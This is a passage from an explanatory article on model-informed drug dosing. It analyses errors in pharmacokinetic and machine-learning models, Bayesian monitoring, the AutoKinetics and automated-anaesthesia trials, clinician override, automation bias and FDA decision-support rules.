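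The model overpredicted the peak because the data lacked early samples. A very small central volume produces an enormous peak, but the predicted curve can still match the four-hour measurement if the drug then moves quickly into other tissues. This error would make a dosing program too cautious, but with another drug, the same lack of early data could hide a peak above the ceiling.

Simple constraints made large errors less common. With 20 training patients, 18% of the unconstrained networks had an error more than one and a half times the typical error. Keeping each parameter within a plausible range reduced this to 3%. Using the same value for all patients for each of the two parameters that mainly affect the early part of the curve reduced it to zero. This second constraint had an advantage because the simulated patients did not differ in those two parameters.

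The researchers then used data from 69 real patients. The average error was 13.0 IU/dL for their best constrained network, 13.7 IU/dL for the best traditional model, and 14.8 IU/dL for the network without constraints. A network that had to learn the equations as well as the parameters had the largest error, 19.5 IU/dL. But these measurements were also taken at about 4, 24 and 48 hours, so the comparison does not test the predicted peaks, which a ceiling usually limits.

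### Small samples and unfamiliar patients

The haemophilia study also shows that a network trained on few patients can learn false patterns. When the researchers added three random, meaningless patient characteristics to the inputs, the typical error of a network trained on 20 patients rose from about 13 to 18 IU/dL. With 120 training patients, the extra inputs did little harm. A hospital with records of a few dozen patients and a long list of laboratory values is much closer to the 20-patient case.

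More training data help less if the training patients differ from those the model is used on. Iwata and colleagues simulated 10,000 people receiving remifentanil and divided them into ten groups by age, lean mass and two concentrations. They tested a random forest on one group after training it on either the most similar group or the least similar one. The table gives the mean squared error of log concentration.

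| Training patients | Similar to the test patients | Unlike the test patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.114 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.061 |
| 500 | 0.003 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.036 |

Data from 50 similar patients were more useful than data from 1,000 dissimilar ones. The model's task was also easy, because it received two measured concentrations from each test patient and every patient had the same infusion. Because the infusion did not vary, the model could not learn the effect of dose from this data.

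On data from 64 real adults, who had received different infusions, the random forest had a slightly lower error than a traditional population model (0.041 against 0.051). The forest had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers fitted the population model to only two measurements per person, while the forest also learned from measurements at the times it had to predict. Even so, the population model did better at 30 and 50 minutes.

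Before making a recommendation, a dosing program can check whether the patient's age, weight, kidney function and dose fall within the ranges in its training data. This check would have excluded the children in the remifentanil study. It is less reliable for unusual combinations, such as a very low weight with excellent kidney function, where each value is within its range but no training patient had both.

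### Choosing among published vancomycin models

Pharmacologists have published more than 70 models for vancomycin, and choosing among them can matter more than refining any one of them. In *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations*, Laas, Metsvaht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of these models on intensive-care patients in Tartu, Estonia. The predictions used only the patients' characteristics, without earlier blood samples. The models' average absolute errors ranged from 25.8% to 119.8%.

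The researchers then built a tool that chooses a model for each patient. They used a genetic algorithm to search for a useful set of models and trained a decision tree to choose among them. The final tree uses only kidney function and the day of treatment. It picks one model for patients with very poor kidney function, another for the first day of treatment or unusually high kidney function, and a third for all other cases. The third model was also the best single model overall.

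| | Selection tool | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error, training data | 22.8% | 26.0% |
| Average absolute error, new data | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Average error (bias), new data | −2.8% | −1.5% |

The tool was more precise but more biased. Its advantage in precision shrank from 3.2 percentage points in the training data to 1.8 in the new data. It chose the best of its six candidate models in 62% of training cases and 47% of new ones. If the errors are log-normal, a gain of 1.8 points would let a clinician target a concentration only about 3% higher without raising the probability of exceeding the ceiling.

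The ranking also changed in a different test, which involved predicting the third measured concentration in 38 new courses of treatment. When both methods also used the two earlier measurements, the single model had a smaller average absolute error (12.9% against 18.9%) and the tool had less bias (−1.0% against 4.2%). With so few courses and such small differences, neither method is clearly better.

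Laas and colleagues' definition of error also matters for safety, because they divide by the measured concentration instead of the predicted one. If the prediction is 10 mg/L and the patient's concentration is 20 mg/L, the error is 50%. If the prediction is 20 mg/L and the concentration is 10 mg/L, the error is 100%. A twofold underprediction therefore adds half as much error as a twofold overprediction. Choosing models by this measure favours those that predict low, which is the wrong preference when the aim is to keep concentrations below a ceiling.

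The size of the errors also makes the bias hard to interpret. If errors of this size are log-normal, a model that predicted too high as often as too low would have an average error of about −6%, not zero. On that assumption, the measured concentration was typically about 3% above the tool's prediction and 5% above the single model's, so the tool would be less biased. Laas and colleagues acknowledge that the differences they found are small and that justifying the tool would require analysing how many future patients it would overdose or underdose, which they did not do.

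## Measurement, feedback and human override during treatment

Once treatment begins, evidence from the patient can correct a model's errors. A laboratory can measure the drug in the blood, a monitor can track its effect, and a clinician can refuse or stop a dose. All of these take time, and some drugs cause harm before anyone can react.

### From a blood sample to a new dose

In therapeutic drug monitoring, clinicians measure a drug's concentration during treatment and adjust the dose. *From Intelligent Operating Room to Smart ICU* notes that a concentration alone may not be enough to determine the best next dose. A dosing program therefore uses Bayesian estimation to combine the measurement with a population model, updates its estimates of the patient's clearance and volume of distribution, and recalculates the dose.

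The invented patient receives 1,000 mg every 12 hours, with a ceiling of 40 mg/L, and clears 2.5 L/h when the model expects 5 L/h. In this example, clearance varies by 30% between patients, measurements have a standard error of 1 mg/L, and the volume is known to be 50 L. The model predicts 6 mg/L just before the second dose, but the laboratory measures 11 mg/L then and 17 mg/L just before the third dose. The table shows the highest repeated dose that the program would then allow.

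| Samples used | Estimated clearance | Highest dose allowed every 12 hours | True peak at steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 L/h | 1,400 mg | 62 mg/L |
| One | 2.85 L/h | 990 mg | 43.9 mg/L |
| Two | 2.58 L/h | 920 mg | 40.8 mg/L |
| True clearance known | 2.5 L/h | 900 mg | 39.9 mg/L |

One sample removes most of the excess. The estimate is still too high because Bayesian estimation pulls an unusual patient's estimate towards the average, so the program needs a safety margin even after a measurement.

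The sample also has to be taken early enough to change the dose before the concentration gets too high. Roggeveen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Right dose, right now*, report that monitoring by hospital pharmacists typically leads to a dose change every 24 to 72 hours. On 1,000 mg every 12 hours, this patient first passes the 40 mg/L ceiling at 36 hours. A change at 24 hours would prevent that, but a change at 72 hours would come after three peaks above the ceiling. Even after the drug is stopped, a concentration of 60 mg/L takes about 8 hours to fall to 40 mg/L at a half-life of 13.9 hours. A local anaesthetic can cause a seizure within minutes, so a laboratory result mostly helps to explain what happened.

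*Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) found 15 studies of Bayesian dosing software in everyday use, 11 of them on vancomycin. Hospitals mostly used the software after measuring a patient's drug concentration. Most studies that assessed whether patients reached the target AUC found an improvement, and some found less kidney injury. Alghamdi did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias, and hospitals where the software failed may be less likely to publish.

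### Individualised propofol in heart surgery

Propofol should suit this approach because a bedside analyser can measure it in under five minutes. Absalom and Schnider discuss a trial in Groningen that tested it in 120 patients having coronary bypass surgery. All received propofol from a target-controlled pump running an early version of the Eleveld model. Researchers took arterial blood 10, 35 and 50 minutes after the infusion began. At 60 minutes they used the results to adapt the model to each patient in one group and left it unchanged in the other. The anaesthetists did not know which patients had an adapted model.

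| After 60 minutes | Unchanged model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (measured against predicted concentration) | +12% | −0.3% |
| Typical size of the error | 18% | 15% |

Adaptation removed the bias, but the difference in typical error was not statistically significant. Absalom and Schnider describe precision as worse after adaptation, but these figures do not support that. Blood pressure, heart rate and depth of anaesthesia were also similar in the two groups.

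One reason is that the unchanged Eleveld model was already accurate. Its typical error was 17%, compared with 31% for the Schnider model and 85% for the Marsh model on the same infusions. With either of those models, there would have been far more error for adaptation to correct.

The error also varied within each patient, typically by about 10 percentage points around that patient's median, and correcting the patient's average error does not remove this variation. Three samples from the first 50 minutes contain little information about how propofol moves into and out of fat, which matters more later in an operation. Adaptation changes a model's parameters but not its structure, so it cannot fix the structure if the three compartments describe the body poorly.

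Removing the bias could, however, help keep patients below a safety ceiling. If the errors are log-normal, a target of 3.5 mg/L would put about 15% of patients above 5 mg/L with the unchanged model's errors and about 5% with the adapted model's. The trial did not test this, and another group of patients might have a smaller bias or one in the opposite direction.

The method also adds risks. The analyser sometimes failed, and some patients dropped out of the trial as a result. A falsely low measurement would be more dangerous than a missing one, because the program would overestimate how quickly the patient clears propofol and increase the infusion. A developer can limit this risk by requiring a second sample before the program raises a dose sharply.

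### AutoKinetics at the bedside

Blood samples cannot guide the first dose. *Right Dose, Right Now* (Roggeveen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes AutoKinetics, software that advises intensive-care doctors in Amsterdam on antibiotic dosing from the first dose. Every few minutes it collects data from the hospital's electronic records. It then applies a published population model, recalibrated on local patients, and updates the model if a measured concentration is available.

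For vancomycin, the daily dose is the target AUC multiplied by the patient's estimated clearance. The software tries dosing intervals from the standard interval to one that gives six doses a day, and adds a loading dose if necessary. Each antibiotic has a maximum dose and a maximum peak concentration. If no intermittent regimen stays within these limits, the software can suggest a continuous infusion. If that fails too, it refers the doctor to a pharmacist or the support team.

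Roggeveen and colleagues' risk analysis separated the risk of using a pharmacokinetic model from the risk of delivering its advice through software. They added several protections:

- AutoKinetics cannot change a prescription. A doctor has to enter every order, which the developers call an "air gap" between the software and the patient.
- A warning appears if the advised daily dose is more than twice or less than half the standard one.
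- Another warning appears if the data are older than they should be, for example if the last creatinine result is more than a day old.
- The advice is always a complete dose, never "increase by 200 mg". The software may not yet have received the latest order, and a relative change could then apply to the wrong dose.

The warning about old data covers a case that the dose warning can miss. In the published vancomycin model, vancomycin clearance is 4.58 L/h when creatinine clearance is 100 mL/min, so a target AUC of 500 mg·h/L requires 2,290 mg a day. If the patient's kidney function has halved since the last blood test, the same dose eventually produces an AUC of 1,000 mg·h/L. The dose warning would not appear, because 2,290 mg is close to a standard dose of 2,000 mg.

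The developers compared the software with current practice using records from 97 patients whose vancomycin doses pharmacists had adjusted after a blood test. They estimated what the concentrations would have been over the next 24 hours if the doctors had followed AutoKinetics instead. Patients would have spent more time between 10 and 30 mg/L and less time below 10, and more of them would have had an AUC of 400–600. These results are encouraging, but the developers used the same model to choose the software's doses and to estimate their results, which favours the software. The reduction in time below 10 mg/L also doesn't show that fewer patients would have exceeded 30 mg/L.

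### The randomised trial

The 2022 trial by Roggeveen and colleagues compared AutoKinetics with standard dosing in 252 patients with sepsis or septic shock at two hospitals. The trial ended early because of the pandemic. Its main outcome was whether exposure reached a minimum target in the first 24 hours.

| Antibiotic | Reached the target with AutoKinetics | Reached the target with standard dosing |
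|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin | 69% | 3% |
| Vancomycin | 100% | 93% |
| Ceftriaxone | 95% | 97% |
| Meropenem | 63% | 80% |

Only the ciprofloxacin difference was statistically significant, and it came from a higher median dose of 2,600 mg a day, compared with 1,000 mg. The vancomycin and meropenem groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

The targets in the AutoKinetics trial had no upper limit. A patient on vancomycin counted as a success with any AUC above 300, even one of 900. The targets therefore tested protection against underdosing, and the trial's evidence about overdosing comes from clinical outcomes. Mortality was similar with AutoKinetics and standard dosing. New kidney injury occurred in 33% of patients with AutoKinetics and 42% with standard dosing, a difference that could be due to chance.

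Roggeveen and colleagues conclude that even large dose changes were safe. Of the 36 patients who received more than twice the standard dose, 16 (44%) developed new kidney injury, about the same share as with standard dosing. But with so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 60%. A very large increase in harm is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

### Measuring the effect instead

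Anaesthetists usually adjust propofol by the BIS and blood pressure, which corrects for differences in patients' sensitivity to the drug as well as in its concentration. Absalom and Schnider argue that the value of target-controlled infusion is that it helps anaesthetists find the right concentration for each patient, and that more accurate models would add little.

The BIS does not measure how much drug is in the blood. If surgery becomes more painful, the BIS may rise while the propofol concentration stays the same, and a controller that gives more propofol in response may be treating pain with the wrong drug. Muscle activity and a poor electrode signal also distort the BIS, so British and Japanese guidelines tell anaesthetists to check the signal quality and the raw brain waves. Blood pressure can also mislead a controller, because bleeding can lower it as well as propofol.

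Giving anaesthetists more advice based on the drug's effect does not necessarily help. Absalom and Schnider describe a trial of 100 patients in which anaesthetists worked with or without a program that learned each patient's sensitivity and continuously suggested a target concentration. The suggestions did not improve control of the depth of anaesthesia.

### Automated anaesthesia under supervision

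A controller can also adjust the drugs itself, based on the monitor's readings. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) tested such a system in 120 patients at five Japanese hospitals. The system controlled the drugs for half of the patients, and anaesthetists adjusted them by hand for the other half.

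The system records pairs of BIS values and calculated propofol concentrations as the patient falls asleep. It fits a curve to them, finds the concentration at which this patient's BIS would be 45, and adjusts the infusion to hold that concentration. No monitor measures pain reliably, so the system sets remifentanil from the way it interacts with propofol. Raising remifentanil reduces the amount of propofol the patient needs, but this effect levels off, and the system aims for a point near that plateau. For rocuronium, which relaxes the muscles, the system uses a monitor that stimulates a nerve four times and counts the twitches, and it aims for one twitch.

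| Share of operating time within the target | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sedation | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Pain control | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Muscle relaxation | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| All three at once | 87.2% | 65.2% |

Most of the advantage came from muscle relaxation, which Nagata and colleagues consider the least important of the three. The comparison also somewhat favours automated control, because much of the score came from the monitors that guided it. Adverse events occurred in 90% of patients with automated control and in all patients with manual control, and none were serious.

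The study is weaker evidence about overdosing. Nobody measured plasma concentrations, and the target BIS range was 35 to 55, so values from 35 to 40 counted as adequate. The pain score counted sudden rises in blood pressure and heart rate but not falls. Only four patients had severe systemic disease.

The safety features added for propofol mainly protect against waking during surgery. The target concentration cannot go below 1.4 mg/L, or 1.0 mg/L in patients aged 80 or over. In one patient, the BIS was often below 35 even at this minimum, so the system kept giving propofol to someone who was already too deeply anaesthetised. When the BIS signal is poor, the system gradually raises the target. This is sensible if the greater danger is waking, but it means a loose electrode could raise the concentration. An anaesthetist watched every patient continuously, and Nagata and colleagues say the system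 cannot replace one.

### Alarms, disengagement and deferral

An alarm is only useful if staff still pay attention to it. Suppose 5% of patients exceed a concentration ceiling, and an alarm detects 90% of them but also sounds for 10% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, it sounds correctly for 45 and falsely for 95, so about two in three alarms are false. Roggeveen and colleagues designed AutoKinetics to interrupt staff rarely because constant pop-ups in hospital software can cause errors.

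Some machines that deliver inhaled anaesthetics turn off automatic control if certain readings become unsafe, according to TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026*, a podcast from an American conference. The anaesthetist sets a target for the gas the patient breathes out, and the machine adjusts the vapour and the gas flow to reach it. These machines have an advantage over propofol pumps because they can measure the anaesthetic in every breath.

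For an infusion, the developer also has to decide what the pump does after the controller disengages. Continuing at the last rate may be dangerous, because a rate that is safe for an hour can be too high for longer. Stopping the pump protects against overdose but could let the patient wake. The fallback rate should be safe indefinitely, and an alarm should warn the anaesthetist that the patient may soon need more of the drug.

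A program can also defer before it gives any advice, as the controller for burn patients did, but it will not defer if it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

### When clinicians accept a wrong dose

The air gap in AutoKinetics depends on doctors noticing bad advice. In the trial, they rejected fewer than 2% of recommendations. Later analysis showed that the ceftriaxone model tended to cause overdosing and the meropenem model underdosing.

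The low rejection rate does not prove that the doctors were careless, because they had no ceftriaxone or meropenem measurements to check the software against during treatment. The laboratory froze those samples and analysed them up to a year later. Some doctors may also have accepted the advice on screen and then ordered a different dose. But a low rejection rate limits how much human review can protect patients. If 5% of recommended doses were too high and doctors rejected 2% of all recommendations, at least three in five of the excessive doses would reach patients, even if every rejected dose was too high.

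Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion (FDA, 2026). It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. The FDA warns that the bias is stronger in emergencies, when clinicians have no time to consider other information. This is a particular problem in anaesthesia, where clinicians may have only minutes to respond to an overdose.

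Clinicians also make mistakes without any software. Absalom and Schnider cite a British audit of cardiac arrests during intravenous anaesthesia, in which care before the arrest was judged poor in more than half the cases. One problem was that anaesthetists had not adapted the dose or starting target to the patient. A safe system therefore needs both a hard cap on the dose and a clinician who can override the software, because they protect against different errors.

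### Regulation in late 2026

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which became final in January, gives the current interpretation. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the table. The entries for the two dosing systems apply the criteria to typical cases and are not FDA rulings.

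| Criterion for exemption | Program that advises on vancomycin after one blood test | Controller that sets propofol from the BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Met: a single laboratory result is medical information | Not met: the BIS comes from a continuous signal |
| Works from medical information about the patient or from accepted sources | Met | Not met |
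| Supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Uncertain if the program gives only one dose | Not met: it sets the dose itself |
| Lets the professional review the basis of the advice | Met if the program explains its inputs, method and validation, and the decision is not urgent | Not met: it acts within seconds |

Even the vancomycin program is a borderline case. Software that gives a specific treatment instruction fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA gives the example of a program that recommends a particular antibiotic, but does not explain whether a single dose chosen from many possible doses would qualify.

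Repeated blood tests also make it uncertain whether dosing software counts as a device. The FDA treats software that analyses a series of troponin results (a marker of heart damage) over 24 hours as a device, because the series forms a pattern. It might treat a Bayesian program that used several vancomycin concentrations the same way, although it acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements.

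The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation from March, includes two examples that are closer to dosing. An app that calculates insulin doses for patients is a device, because its user is not a health professional and the decision is urgent. Software that uses the concentration of digoxin, a heart drug, to assess poisoning and recommend an antidote is also a device. The criteria determine whether the FDA oversees a program, but they set no limit on drug concentration. An exempt program could recommend doses without the FDA having checked its concentration limit.

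Target-controlled infusion, in which a pump adjusts propofol to a calculated target, is common in other countries, but the FDA has not approved it, TopMedTalk reported in October 2026. American anaesthetists can, however, use machines that automatically adjust inhaled anaesthetics to a measured target.

In the European Union, software such as AutoKinetics needs certification under the Medical Device Regulation before a company can sell it. When Roggeveen and colleagues described AutoKinetics in 2020, it had no certificate, and hospitals could use it only for research with ethical approval. British device law applies the same principles of safety and performance to AI as to other devices, according to a September 2026 panel in TopMedTalk's *Regulating AI in Perioperative Medicine*. Japan's society of anaesthetists published guidelines for automated systems in 2023, before the system that Nagata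 and colleagues tested went on sale. The guidelines set conditions for the hospitals and anaesthetists that use these systems.
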